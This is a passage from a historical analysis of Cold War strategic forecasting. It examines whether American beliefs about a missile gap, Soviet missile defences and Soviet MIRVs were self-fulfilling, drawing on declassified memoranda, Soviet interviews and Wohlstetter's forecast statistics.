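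McNamara rejected a force large enough for a first strike, partly because the Soviets would probably find it intolerable and might respond with an arms race. He also thought the Air Force's extra missiles would achieve little. In his middle case for 1967, the forces the services wanted would cost about $10 billion more than those he recommended and destroy the same 79 per cent of Soviet urban industry.

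Several of Kennedy's advisers thought this reasoning also counted against McNamara's own number. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reports the views of a group that included Jerome Wiesner, the White House science adviser. Most of them thought the planned force was larger than anyone could justify "on purely military grounds", particularly after the latest intelligence. Carl Kaysen, a deputy national security adviser, and the Bureau of the Budget also argued for cuts, without success.

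The same memorandum raised the possibility that the American build-up would lead the Soviet Union to a major increase "which they otherwise might not do". This possibility, described to the president in advance, was the third link in a self-fulfilling belief. As a slight remedy, the memorandum suggested that the administration could stress the slowing pace of the build-up when presenting its budget, if the danger seemed significant.

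### Bargaining, insurance and safe forces

Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) explains the size of the Minuteman force mainly by bargaining. On his account, the White House staff would have accepted a smaller force and the Air Force wanted a far larger one, so McNamara chose a figure he could defend to the Air Force and Congress. In an often repeated story, Kennedy asked McNamara why he wanted 950 Minutemen if about half as many would do. McNamara supposedly answered that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered.

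That story is second-hand, but an internal comment from 1963, published by the Office of the Historian, supports Ball's account. The official who wrote it compared three years of McNamara's plans and found that the number of missiles hardly changed even though the argument kept changing.

| Year of plan | Main purpose of the force | US ballistic missiles planned | Urgent Soviet targets expected |
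|---|---|---|---|
| 1961, for 1967 | Attacking Soviet forces in a controlled way | 1,987 | 1,225 |
| 1962, for 1968 | Limiting damage to the United States | 2,163 | 848 |
| 1963, for 1969 | Destroying Soviet society in retaliation | 1,972 | 750 |

If expected Soviet targets had determined the size of the American force, it should have shrunk by more than a third. The official suggested that McNamara might regard his numbers as the minimum the services would accept. The official did not press for a cut himself, partly because he did not want to invite attacks in the name of "Goldwaterism", a reference to Barry Goldwater, the hawkish senator who ran for president the next year.

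The strongest military argument for about 1,000 Minuteman missiles assumed pessimistic conditions. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, Budget Director Kermit Gordon used McNamara's own figures for 1969. The goal was to be able to kill 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry after absorbing an attack. Under expected conditions, the United States could do this without any Minutemen, because its other forces would kill 50 per cent of the population and destroy 57 per cent of industry. Under pessimistic conditions, it would need about 950 Minutemen.

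Whether the missiles were excessive therefore depends on how likely the pessimistic case was. The official who wrote the 1963 comment counted six assumptions in it, including ones about Soviet defences and the reliability of American missiles. Each might be a reasonable precaution on its own, but even if each bad outcome was as likely as the expected one, the chance of all six together was (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, assuming they were independent.

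The United States needed some protected missiles even without a missile gap. Its first ICBMs were few and mostly exposed, and its bombers sat on a limited number of bases. McNamara pointed out that even with three times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union, America would have a weak deterrent if they were unprotected and close together. Since the Soviets had a few hundred ICBMs by the mid-1960s, a correct estimate in 1958 would still have justified Polaris and Minuteman, though perhaps later and in smaller numbers.

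Belief in the missile gap may also have had effects after it was corrected, because it had changed what voters and Congress expected. The advisers who wrote to Kennedy in November 1961 worried about a widespread belief that security required "ever-increasing strategic missile forces". Two years later, one of the objections Gordon listed to slowing Minuteman was that a budget with no new strategic build-up would be hard to get approved. Kennedy had helped create that difficulty. On a secret White House recording, McNamara blamed the "myth" of the gap on patriotic but emotional people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy joked that he was one of those who had spread it.

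The false estimate probably sped up the programme in early 1961 and made it harder to stop later. The evidence for the speed-up is good because the dates are close. The later effect is plausible, but Air Force ambition and worst-case planning would have pushed up the number of missiles even without talk of a missile gap.

### The end of the bluff

The Soviet side of the sequence began before Kennedy took office. Tim Naftali, a historian who has used Soviet leadership records, told the JFK Library forum that Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to spend less on the armed forces and more on consumers. He would cut conventional forces and invest in strategic missiles, but the missiles would take years to develop, and until then he had to hide the Soviet Union's weakness. John Prados, another historian on the panel, added that a Soviet spy on the staff of the Joint Chiefs had access to the American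 estimates, so Khrushchev may have known how well the bluff was working.

Gilpatric publicly dispelled the idea of a missile gap on 21 October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, when he told business leaders in Virginia that the American forces left after a surprise attack could do at least as much damage as a Soviet first strike. Khrushchev had once told his son that the number of Soviet missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power, and after the speech they had much less reason to believe in it.

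In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium- and intermediate-range missiles to Cuba. The Soviets planned to have 40 launchers there, slightly more than the 38 ICBM launchers in the Soviet Union that summer. Khrushchev could thus roughly double the number of missiles able to reach the United States by moving types he already had. Kahan and Long's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* treats the crisis as part of this interaction between the two countries' strategic policies.

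American superiority is a persuasive explanation for the Cuban deployment, but its influence is hard to separate from Khrushchev's wish to protect Cuba from an American invasion. That superiority also did not come directly from belief in a missile gap. The United States already led in bombers, and few of Kennedy's additional missiles were in service by the spring of 1962. Gilpatric's speech mainly revealed an advantage that already existed. The Soviet response was also very different from the forecast of hundreds of ICBMs based in the Soviet Union.

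Khrushchev withdrew the missiles that autumn. In return, the United States secretly agreed to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, as the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* recounts.

### The Soviet build-up, year by year

The large increase in Soviet ICBMs came later. These are the yearly counts of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research body in London:

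| Year | Soviet ICBMs | Change | American ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 200 | – | 834 |
| 1965 | 270 | +70 | 854 |
| 1966 | 300 | +30 | 904 |
| 1967 | 460 | +160 | 1,054 |
| 1968 | 800 | +340 | 1,054 |
| 1969 | 1,050 | +250 | 1,054 |
| 1970 | 1,300 | +250 | 1,054 |
| 1971 | 1,510 | +210 | 1,054 |
| 1972 | 1,527 | +17 | 1,054 |

The Soviet ICBM force grew fastest just after the American force stopped growing. This could still have been a delayed reaction, because the Soviet launchers that appeared in 1967 and 1968 came from decisions made several years earlier, when the Minuteman force was growing quickly. Soviet growth nearly stopped in 1972, when the two governments agreed to freeze the number of ICBM launchers.

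Humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis, a popular explanation for the Soviet build-up, may explain why the Soviets wanted so many new ICBMs, but it can't explain why they wanted a new generation of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* puts the balance during the crisis at about 5,100 deliverable American weapons to 300 Soviet ones, and describes a Soviet leadership determined never to be humiliated again. Two new missiles, the SS-9 and SS-11, accounted for most of the growth that followed. The Soviet government approved the heavy SS-9 in the spring of 1962, months before the crisis, and the lighter and much more numerous SS-11 in March 1963, months after it.

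Khrushchev's fall in October 1964 has a similar weakness as an explanation. Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues were more generous to the armed forces and built both missiles in such large numbers, but they had inherited the missiles themselves. In a history thesis, *The Evolution of Soviet Strategic Arms, 1945-1972*, Gorton (1980) links the drive for parity to the party congress of 1966. Gorton also argues that the gaps America imagined led to a real one that Moscow then had to close.

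### What Soviet officials said afterwards

The most direct evidence of Soviet motives comes from interviews with former generals, military analysts and weapons designers in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). The interviews were conducted for the Pentagon during and after the Soviet collapse. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) published the study and summarised its findings.

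Nearly all the Soviet interviewees said they had believed that the United States was preparing for a first strike. They had wanted superiority, especially in ICBMs, because they thought America was trying to keep its lead and they feared "a serious negative gap in capabilities". Unlike the missile gap Americans had feared, this one was real until the end of the 1960s. The Soviets still did not feel safe when they had more ICBMs than the United States.

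Some of this fear rested on a misreading. Soviet officers saw in satellite photographs that American silos were close together and thought them poorly protected. They concluded that the missiles were meant for a first strike, since they would not survive a Soviet one. McNamara had chosen the Minuteman partly because he thought its silos were dispersed and hard to destroy.

The fear did have some basis. McNamara told WGBH that the Strategic Air Command had a plan to attack Soviet nuclear forces first, though he and Kennedy thought it would leave too many Soviet weapons intact. American war plans also included an option to strike pre-emptively if the Soviets seemed about to attack.

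The interviews also support a domestic explanation. Former officials described an "internal arms race", in which design bureaus produced several ICBMs for the same task and factories delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for. When some officials proposed cutting the number of missiles, industry leaders objected that workers would lose their jobs. Hines and his colleagues concluded that American analysts had mistaken the output of this system for a sign of aggressive intent.

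Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded that industry had so much influence over the size of the force. There are good reasons to share his doubt. Many of the interviewees were soldiers, who had an interest in blaming industry for waste. General Makhmut Gareev said that when Dmitri Ustinov, a leader of the defence industry, became defence minister, the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy", but that was in 1976, after the ICBM force had stopped growing. The study also attributes industry's power partly to Brezhnev's health, which began to fail in the early 1970s. Industry may have been powerful earlier too, but these examples are weak evidence of its influence on the decisions of 1962 to 1966.

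Fear and industrial interest can also reinforce each other. A factory manager who wants another order will find it easier to get one if the leadership believes an American attack is possible. Burr and Savranskaya caution that people remember selectively, and they wish the interviewers had asked whether Soviet officials considered how their own forces looked to Washington.

### How much the extra American missiles mattered

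American superiority is the best-supported reason for the Soviet build-up, since it fits the interviews, the Cuban deployment and the choice of weapons. But the belief in a missile gap was self-fulfilling only if the Soviets were responding to the missiles that the United States added because of its false estimate, and the United States would have been well ahead without those missiles.

If the United States had stopped at Eisenhower's 540 Minutemen and kept the 54 older Titan missiles it still had in 1967, the Soviets would have matched its ICBM force between 1967 and 1968 instead of in 1969. If they had wanted only to match it, they would then have had some reason to stop at about 600. But after matching the actual American force, they built over 470 more. Perhaps they were compensating for America's submarines and bombers, an imbalance that especially worried them. They may also have wanted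 superiority for its own sake, or found it hard to stop production.

The American official who reviewed the 1963 plan thought that adding or removing a few hundred Minutemen "probably would not affect the Soviets much" unless Washington told them explicitly that it was cutting its goals. This was only an informed guess, but he favoured a smaller force and might have been expected to argue the opposite.

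The Pentagon's own *History of the Strategic Arms Competition* reached a similarly mixed conclusion. In its main volume, the historian Ernest May and two colleagues found that each country influenced the other, but that neither had built its forces only as a direct and immediate reaction to its rival. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger commissioned the history in the summer of 1974, according to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *US weapons secrets revealed*. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) wrote in a supporting study that no comprehensive account of the competition from 1945 to 1972 yet existed. May and his colleagues had access to secret American files but not to Soviet ones, so their account of American decisions is much more secure than their account of Soviet motives.

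The later interviews supplied some of the missing evidence, but they are recollections rather than records of decisions. None of this evidence links the number of ICBMs Soviet leaders ordered to the number of Minutemen America added because of the missile gap. The Soviet counter-response is therefore inferred from timing and from a general fear of American superiority. Even if one accepts that inference, the fourth link, resemblance, is weak because the dates don't match. The Soviet Union did not pass 500 ICBMs, the number the agencies had predicted for the early 1960s, until after 1967.

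## Expected Soviet missile defences and the American decision to build MIRVs

The United States stopped adding ICBMs in 1967 but kept adding warheads by using MIRVs, which let one missile attack several targets. The usual explanation is that American officials expected the Soviet Union to protect its cities with anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems and wanted enough warheads to overwhelm them. The Soviet Union built only a small fraction of the interceptors that some Americans expected, but by the mid-1970s it had MIRVs of its own.

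### How extra warheads defeat a defence

A MIRVed missile carries its warheads on a small platform with its own guidance system and low-thrust engines. Once the main engines have burned out, the platform steers towards the first target, releases a warhead, changes course and releases the next. The targets can be hundreds of kilometres apart, according to Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin's Soviet chapter in a Stimson Center book on MIRVs. In 1964 the US Navy introduced a simpler payload on its Polaris submarines, which scattered three warheads around a single target.

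If the warheads are far enough apart, the defender needs at least one interceptor for each. Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain* gives the example of a city with 100 interceptors. An attacker who sends 150 warheads is sure to get at least 50 through. That takes 150 missiles with one warhead each, but only 15 with ten each. For every additional ten-warhead missile, the defender must buy ten more interceptors. Decoys are lighter than warheads, but a good radar might tell the two apart, so an attacker could be certain of overwhelming the defence only by using real warheads.

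The drawback is that each warhead must be small. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the decision, cites an example that Paul Nitze gave Congress in 1967. Ten 50-kiloton warheads have a twentieth of the explosive power of one 10-megaton warhead, but they could destroy ten times as many airfields or other unprotected targets, and 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos. MIRVs are therefore useful even against a country with no missile defences, which makes it hard to tell why the United States wanted them.

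### What the Soviets were building

American intelligence had good evidence of Soviet ABM research. In April 1960 a U-2 photographed two large new radars at the Sary Shagan test centre, and in October 1961 a Soviet official announced a successful interception. The Soviets had also designed a missile, known in the West as Griffon, to shoot down both aircraft and warheads. In a comment published with Wohlstetter's *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, Nitze recalled that Soviet television had shown tests of it in both roles.

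The defences around Moscow were certainly an ABM system. Construction began in 1962, and in November 1964 the Soviets paraded its large interceptor, which the Americans called Galosh. *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Helms to President Johnson* (Helms, 1966) reported that the system would probably work well against a small attack by existing ICBMs but could not cope with a very heavy one. American analysts expected 96 launchers by 1970–71, and possibly 128, but the Soviets stopped at 64.

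The purpose of another system was much less clear. In July 1964 a satellite photographed launch sites of an unfamiliar pattern near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, and Cherepovets, in northern Russia. They lay under the routes that American bombers and ICBMs would take to the European part of the Soviet Union. The photographs showed roads, fences and launch positions, but no missile. Even a photograph of the missile could not have shown how fast it flew or how well its radar tracked a target.

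The main text of the CIA's November 1965 National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, described the new sites as probably a long-range defence against aircraft. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Army and the Air Force thought the sites were more likely for missile defence. The Navy and the National Security Agency leaned towards aircraft defence but thought it was too early to be confident.

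In August 1967 the CIA became more certain that the missile was an anti-aircraft weapon. In early 1966 its analysts had reported a wingless missile with a cluster of boosters, a design suited to intercepting warheads. They now realised that a shadow had misled them and the missile had wings, which are useful only inside the atmosphere. They had also found no storage for nuclear warheads at the sites, and an ABM would probably need a nuclear warhead because it could not count on a direct hit. The Air Force still thought the missile could destroy warheads in space, more than 110 kilometres away, but the military dissents weakened from 1968 and ended in 1971. The missile was the SA-5, an anti-aircraft weapon that could not intercept ballistic missiles.

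Manteuffel quotes a CIA officer who saw institutional interests behind the dissents of 1967. The Army would operate any American ABM system, so it benefited if the Soviets seemed to have one. The Air Force stood to gain a new missile, though it also had a duty to ensure its warheads got through. The Navy's submarines could fire from directions the Tallinn system did not cover, and the Navy saw almost no threat.

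The Soviets may also have been guarding against a threat that did not exist. The SA-5 was well suited to shooting down the B-70, a fast, high-flying bomber that the United States had cancelled years before.

### From precaution to planning assumption

American work on decoys and other ways of getting past defences sped up in 1961, alongside new estimates of Soviet ABMs, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*. Ruchonnet (1976), in *MIRV*, a history written at the Livermore weapons laboratory, dates the MIRV concept to 1962, so the Tallinn sites can't have inspired it. But in November 1964, four months after the satellite found those sites, the Pentagon decided to develop MIRVs for Minuteman and for the submarine missile that became Poseidon.

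McNamara at first wanted to prepare for Soviet missile defences without assuming that the Soviets would build them. In his proposals for fiscal 1967, *Recommended FY67-71 SRF*, he planned to develop decoys and similar devices that the United States could deploy "if needed", once intelligence had detected a Soviet ABM system.

A year later, McNamara went further in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, recommending that the United States put MIRVed Poseidon missiles on 31 submarines and build 400 MIRVed Minuteman IIIs. He thought the forces already planned were adequate against the threat he expected, even if the north-western sites were an effective missile defence or the Soviets copied the Moscow system at other cities. But he could not rule out a far larger Soviet effort, costing about $25 billion over five years, and the new missiles were insurance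 against it.

That effort would have given the Soviets 4,275 reliable interceptors by fiscal 1972. The United States planned to have only 1,000 Minutemen and 656 submarine missiles, too few to exhaust such a defence if each missile presented only one target. The Poseidon and Minuteman forces that McNamara recommended would carry about 6,760 warheads, with ten on each Poseidon, though a Soviet first strike would destroy some of them.

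Around the start of 1967, McNamara made this precaution a planning assumption. In another *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, about a proposed American ABM system, he admitted that he could "only conjecture" how large the Soviet one would eventually be. But because the Soviets had a long record of building defences, he wrote that "we must plan our forces on the assumption" that they would have some kind of ABM system around their major cities by the early 1970s. The intelligence agencies had encouraged this view in the 1965 NIE. They believed the Soviets would defend major urban and industrial areas and could cover 20 to 30 of them by 1975, but the agencies had little confidence in their estimates of scale or timing.

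Soviet spending was far below the level needed for the largest programme, the one McNamara was insuring against. CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) put that year's investment in the Moscow system at $165 million. The largest programme would have cost an average of about $5 billion a year, thirty times as much.

Nitze recalled that in the early 1960s Americans had at one time expected even larger numbers of Soviet interceptors: about 2,000 long-range ones, which destroy warheads above the atmosphere, and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones, which destroy them inside it.

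| | Long-range interceptors | Short-range interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast that Nitze recalled from the early 1960s | 2,000 | 6,000–8,000 |
| McNamara's high case for fiscal 1972 | 2,475 | 1,800 |
| Expected around Moscow by 1970–71 | 96 | None seen |
| Deployed by 1974, according to Nitze | Fewer than 100 | None |

Nitze was writing from memory, and he had some reason to remember a large threat because he had fought as navy secretary to get Poseidon approved. McNamara's table makes Nitze's long-range figure believable, but McNamara did not expect those numbers, so Nitze may have remembered a worst case as a forecast.

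He also pointed out that the Soviets deployed the SA-5 in roughly the numbers that Americans had once forecast for ABMs. The Soviets built more than 100 sites with at least 18 launchers each. The Americans had been about right that the Soviets would build thousands of defensive missiles, but wrong about what those missiles could hit.

### Why the United States wanted MIRVs

John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told Congress in 1968 that MIRVs had not begun as a response to ABMs. He said that planners in 1961–62 had identified more targets than they had Minuteman missiles, and a missile with several warheads could cover several targets. The growth of the target list supports his account. Arbatov and Dvorkin report that the American war plan covered 6,000 sites at the end of 1961 and 10,000 in 1967.

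In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird argued that MIRVs could not be a response to the Galosh, a Soviet missile defence system, because Congress had begun funding MIRVs before anyone knew the Galosh was there. But American officials had known about Soviet ABM research since at least 1960 and could prepare for a defence before the Soviets built it, which weakens his argument.

MIRVs also let McNamara cover more targets while refusing the Air Force more missiles. He announced a ceiling of 1,000 Minutemen in November 1964, the same month as the MIRV decision. The extra warheads strengthened his case against an American ABM system.

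Civilians in the Pentagon had to push both the Air Force and the Navy towards MIRVs. The American chapter of the Stimson Center book draws on Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975), a detailed study of the decision. Greenwood found that many Air Force officers preferred large warheads and knew that MIRVs would weaken their case for more Minutemen. They turned to MIRVs only when that case was "hopeless". Many naval officers feared that Poseidon would take money from shipbuilding. The civilians won over the Air Force partly by agreeing to fund a large warhead that it wanted.

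Herbert York, the Pentagon's first research director, blamed technological momentum. In SIPRI's *The Origins of MIRV* (1973), he traced MIRVs to several separate projects, including a rocket stage that could release satellites into different orbits. He thought that if the government had stopped one line of work, engineers would have reached the same result by another. *The Origin of MIRV* rejects York's argument because a government must still decide to deploy a weapon, and in this case officials had explicitly asked for one. The Soviet Union used a similar technique in its early Venus probes but did not deploy MIRVs until more than a decade later.

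Greenwood nevertheless put the new Soviet defence sites first among the reasons the defence establishment embraced MIRVs in 1964. Expected defences also seem to have influenced the number of warheads. Pentagon civilians wanted Poseidon to carry three large warheads suitable for attacking silos. The Navy's missile office preferred many small ones, partly because it did not want to depend on an Air Force warhead programme. The Navy office won, helped by the argument that more warheads would get past an ABM system more easily. Ten warheads per missile gave the 31 submarines 4,960 in all, whereas three would have given them 1,488. Without the fear of Soviet ABMs, the United States would probably still have built MIRVs, but perhaps with far fewer warheads.

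### Why the fear faded but the programme continued

The first MIRV flight tests took place on 16 August 1968, a year after the CIA had firmly rejected a missile-defence role for the Tallinn system. Manteuffel thinks the October 1968 NIE, in which the Army and Air Force softened their position, came too late to affect deployment. But the United States did not put the first Minuteman III into service until June 1970. In May 1969, *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* argued that the United States had already built or planned enough to overwhelm a far greater ABM threat than the agencies then expected.

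Wood allowed for some surprises, such as the Soviets adapting the Tallinn system to intercept ballistic missiles. That possibility was a reason to keep the option of MIRVs open, but a weak reason to deploy thousands of extra warheads at once.

By then MIRVs had another purpose: to offset the Soviet ICBM build-up. Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, calling MIRVs "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers". The administration apparently never considered not deploying them. The physicist Richard Garwin later recalled that officials did not seriously consider giving up MIRVs even after the 1972 ABM Treaty removed the danger of large Soviet missile defences. They argued that the Soviets would never accept a ban on a weapon that only the Americans had tested. An accurate estimate of the Tallinn system would therefore have removed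 one argument for MIRVs but left several others.

### Did the forecast defeat itself?

In his comment, Nitze attributed the shortage of Soviet interceptors partly to the American response. He wrote that the Soviets had decided a system like Griffon would be ineffective against Poseidon's many warheads and Minuteman III's decoys, so they concentrated on shooting down aircraft. If he was right, the Americans expected a defence, built weapons to defeat it, and so persuaded the Soviets not to build it. This would be a clear case of what Merton called a suicidal prophecy.

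McNamara hoped for something similar. He wrote in his proposals for fiscal 1968 that American planning could "foreclose" any cheap way for the Soviets to protect themselves while keeping a strong deterrent. He also argued against missile defence in person to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967. The National Security Archive describes Kosygin as "bemused".

Nitze's account fits the dates of the Tallinn system poorly. The Soviets were building its sites by July 1964, before the Pentagon had decided to develop MIRVs and before President Johnson announced Poseidon in January 1965. If the Soviets had already designed the system to shoot down aircraft, MIRVs cannot explain that choice. Nitze's account fits the Moscow system better, since the Soviets stopped at half the planned number of launchers after American MIRVs were public knowledge.

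But even 128 interceptors could not have stopped an attack by the 1,700 missiles that the United States already had. By the end of 1969, it was also well understood that missile defences could do little against fairly simple decoys, according to *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2021). The Soviets therefore had good reasons to stop building missile defences even without MIRVs. More American warheads could also have led them to build more defences. The National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (Office of the Historian, 1968) attributed the Soviet Union's large defensive effort mainly to the size and variety of American attack forces.

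Nitze offered no Soviet evidence for his explanation, so it remains a plausible guess, but it still makes the forecast hard to judge. Whatever the reason, most Soviet cities remained undefended against missiles, so the forecast was not self-fulfilling.

### Soviet MIRVs and vulnerable silos

Arbatov and Dvorkin believe that the Soviet Union built MIRVs largely to keep up with the United States. The Soviet government approved a MIRVed heavy missile, the SS-18, in 1969, a year after the first American MIRV tests. It entered service in 1975 with eight warheads, alongside the smaller SS-17 with four and SS-19 with six. The first Soviet submarine missile with MIRVs followed in 1977.

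Domestic politics also affected Soviet missile and warhead numbers. Soviet leaders had meant to choose between the SS-17 and the SS-19, but they accepted both because the two design bureaus had powerful patrons. Military experts preferred fewer warheads per missile because a missile with many warheads is a more tempting target, but the leaders wanted as many warheads as possible.

Arbatov and Dvorkin also mention that the Soviets wanted to get past the ABM system they expected the United States to build. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, by contrast, finds that missile defence played no part in the Soviet decision and that participants in the debate mentioned it only as an unimportant factor. Ruchonnet was already puzzled in 1976 that the Soviets were deploying MIRVs when neither the United States nor China had extensive defences. American MIRVs are a better explanation, but a cheap way to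 multiply warheads would have appealed to Soviet planners even without them.

The Americans had expected Soviet MIRVs by about 1971, some three or four years too early. That forecast is a more plausible example of a self-fulfilling belief than the one about missile defences, because the Soviets later built roughly what the Americans had feared, after the Americans had built it first. The argument is weakest on whether the forecast led the Americans to build their own MIRVs. McNamara's worst case for the early 1970s included 150 Soviet heavy missiles with six warheads each, but he justified American MIRVs mainly by the Soviet missile defences they might have to penetrate.

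MIRVs on both sides made missiles in silos more vulnerable. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and each warhead has a 60 per cent chance of destroying the silo it attacks, so two warheads have an 84 per cent chance. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all its missiles can send two warheads at each of 500 silos and destroy about 420. It has no missiles left, while its victim has 580. With six warheads per missile, the attacker can send two warheads at each of the 1,000 silos using 334 missiles. It destroys about 840 and still has 666 missiles, while its victim has 160.

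The Soviet force of the 1970s was much less capable than this. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces estimates that it could have destroyed only about 20 per cent of Minuteman silos, and that it could not have destroyed more than half until the 1980s. American analysts expected the first Soviet MIRVs too early, but then underestimated how quickly their accuracy would improve.

Some Americans feared that if a Soviet strike destroyed their country's ICBMs, the United States would not dare to retaliate. They thought it could then attack only cities, and the Soviets would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) finds that this fear significantly influenced the American decision to seek a land-based missile that could survive an attack and strike back at Soviet silos. The result was the MX, which carried ten warheads. Years of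 argument failed to produce an acceptable way to protect it, and in 1986 the Air Force put it in ordinary silos.

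## Wohlstetter's count of American forecasts and the replies to it

The bomber gap, the missile gap and the expected Soviet missile defences were all overestimates, but they may be famous because they were so wrong. A fair test of whether Americans usually overestimated the Soviet Union has to include less famous forecasts too. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago known for his earlier work at RAND, published such a test in 1974. He concluded that American forecasts had been too low for a decade after the missile gap.

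### Fifty-one forecasts

Each year the Defense Secretary sent Congress a "posture statement", which defended the proposed budget and forecast Soviet forces several years ahead. For *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, the first of two articles in the magazine *Foreign Policy*, Wohlstetter collected all 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers in the statements from 1962 to 1972. He compared them with American intelligence's later counts of the forces the Soviets had on the forecast dates.

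Wohlstetter preferred the Secretary's statements to intelligence estimates because the Secretary gave precise numbers and used them to justify programmes. The Secretary had also assured Congress that the top of his range was above the highest figure in the national estimates. Wohlstetter left out short-term forecasts that mostly concerned launchers already under construction. Analysts could see those launchers, and the forecasts' mid-range figures were within about 3 per cent of the actual numbers.

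The first ICBM forecast, made in February 1962, was that the Soviets would have 350 to 650 launchers by mid-1967. They had 570, which was within the range but above its midpoint of 500. Few later forecasts came as close.

| | ICBMs | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 51 |
| Middle of range too high | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
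| Top of range too high | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Middle of range as a share of the actual total (average) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.77 | – |
| Forecast increase as a share of the actual increase (average) | 0.33 | 0.47 | – | – | – |

The true number fell inside the forecast range in only 9 of 51 cases and above it in the other 42. The forecasters were overconfident as well as biased toward low numbers. They underestimated the number of bombers because they kept expecting the Soviets to retire old aircraft sooner than actually happened.

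The last row of the table matters most, because a forecast of a total partly counts weapons that already exist. Wohlstetter later explained this with an imaginary forecaster who predicts every year that a rival will add 10 launchers, when it always adds 100. In the first year, the forecast total is 10 and the actual total is 100, a ratio of 0.10. By the tenth year, the forecast is 910 and the actual total is 1,000, a ratio of 0.91. The ratio has risen even though the forecaster still underestimates each year's addition by 90 launchers. After excluding the launchers that analysts already knew about, Wohlstetter found that the Soviets had added about three times as many ICBMs as the middle of the forecast range implied.

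That explanation comes from a 1976 essay reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009). In it Wohlstetter also answered critics who thought the forecasts had improved over time. He found that the ICBM forecasts fell short by an average of 80 silos for each year ahead, and that this shortfall tended to grow from one posture statement to the next.

### Why the forecasts were too low

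The missile gap was probably one cause of the low forecasts. In January 1964 McNamara warned Congress that the record showed "we have consistently overestimated Soviet ICBM strength", and cited three forecasts from 1959 to 1961. The midpoint of the forecast for 1967 that he gave with this warning was 120 launchers too low. The forecast for 1967 made the next year was even lower.

Wohlstetter put more weight on a belief about Soviet aims than on embarrassment, which can't explain why the errors lasted so long. Many American strategists thought a couple of hundred missiles aimed at cities were enough to deter an attack, and in 1964–65 the Soviets had about that many. In April 1965 McNamara told an interviewer there was no sign that the Soviets wanted a force as large as America's. Estimators in 1960 had made much the same mistake in the other direction. Both times, Americans assumed the Soviets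 wanted what an American strategist would have wanted in their place.

Officials and commentators also mistook pauses in construction for the end of the programme. Between October 1966 and October 1967, the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers rose from 340 to 720. In his next statement, McNamara predicted that growth would continue "at a considerably slower rate". Growth did slow, but by much less than he expected.

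The Air Force's record helps test the idea that agencies inflate threats to win money. Its long-range ICBM forecasts were well above the consensus in 1961 and 1962, but then fell. In autumn 1967 it accepted the consensus, on condition that the Soviets put several warheads on their missiles. It was now underestimating the number of missiles along with everyone else, even though it had as much reason as ever to want a large Soviet threat.

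### Threats too large to answer

Wohlstetter's second argument was that even a real overestimate might not produce a build-up, because a response can seem futile if the threat looks large enough. His main example was McNamara's case against a heavy missile defence of American cities. That defence looked less worthwhile the more missiles McNamara expected the Soviets to have.

Low estimates can also encourage spending. In the early 1950s the United States began building a huge air defence system against Soviet bombers. The studies behind it assumed it would not face ICBMs until the late 1960s. If the planners had correctly predicted when the Soviets would have ICBMs, they might have judged the project pointless.

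These examples show that the first link, an overestimate, does not automatically lead to the second, a response at home. But they concern defences, which a rival can overwhelm. A forecast of many Soviet missiles weakened the case for defending cities but strengthened the case for putting American missiles in silos and submarines, where they could survive an attack. An overestimate may therefore change what a country buys without reducing the total.

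### A falling budget

In his second article Wohlstetter asked whether the United States had been racing at all. In 1974 dollars, American spending on strategic forces was above $19 billion in three of the years from 1956 to 1961. From 1961 it fell by an average of about 8 per cent a year, to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of the strategic stockpile had peaked at two and a half times its 1972 level. He argued that new missiles attracted attention, but few people noticed the removal of nearly 1,500 B-47 bombers and most of the country's air defences. Soviet strategic spending had risen fairly steadily. Wohlstetter thought it stretched the word to speak of a race "between parties moving in quite different directions".

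Wohlstetter traced the earlier rise in American spending to the Korean War. In his 1976 essay he put the peak in fiscal 1952, before the bomber gap and the missile gap. Those alarms therefore can't have caused the rise, although they may have helped keep spending high.

However, a country's budget can fall while its threat to the other side grows. Most of the expense of a missile is in buying it, and keeping it in its silo for years afterward costs much less. The number of American offensive warheads rose by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, though their average yield fell by more than three-quarters. Wohlstetter's warhead figures stop in 1972, when the United States had only begun to deploy MIRVs.

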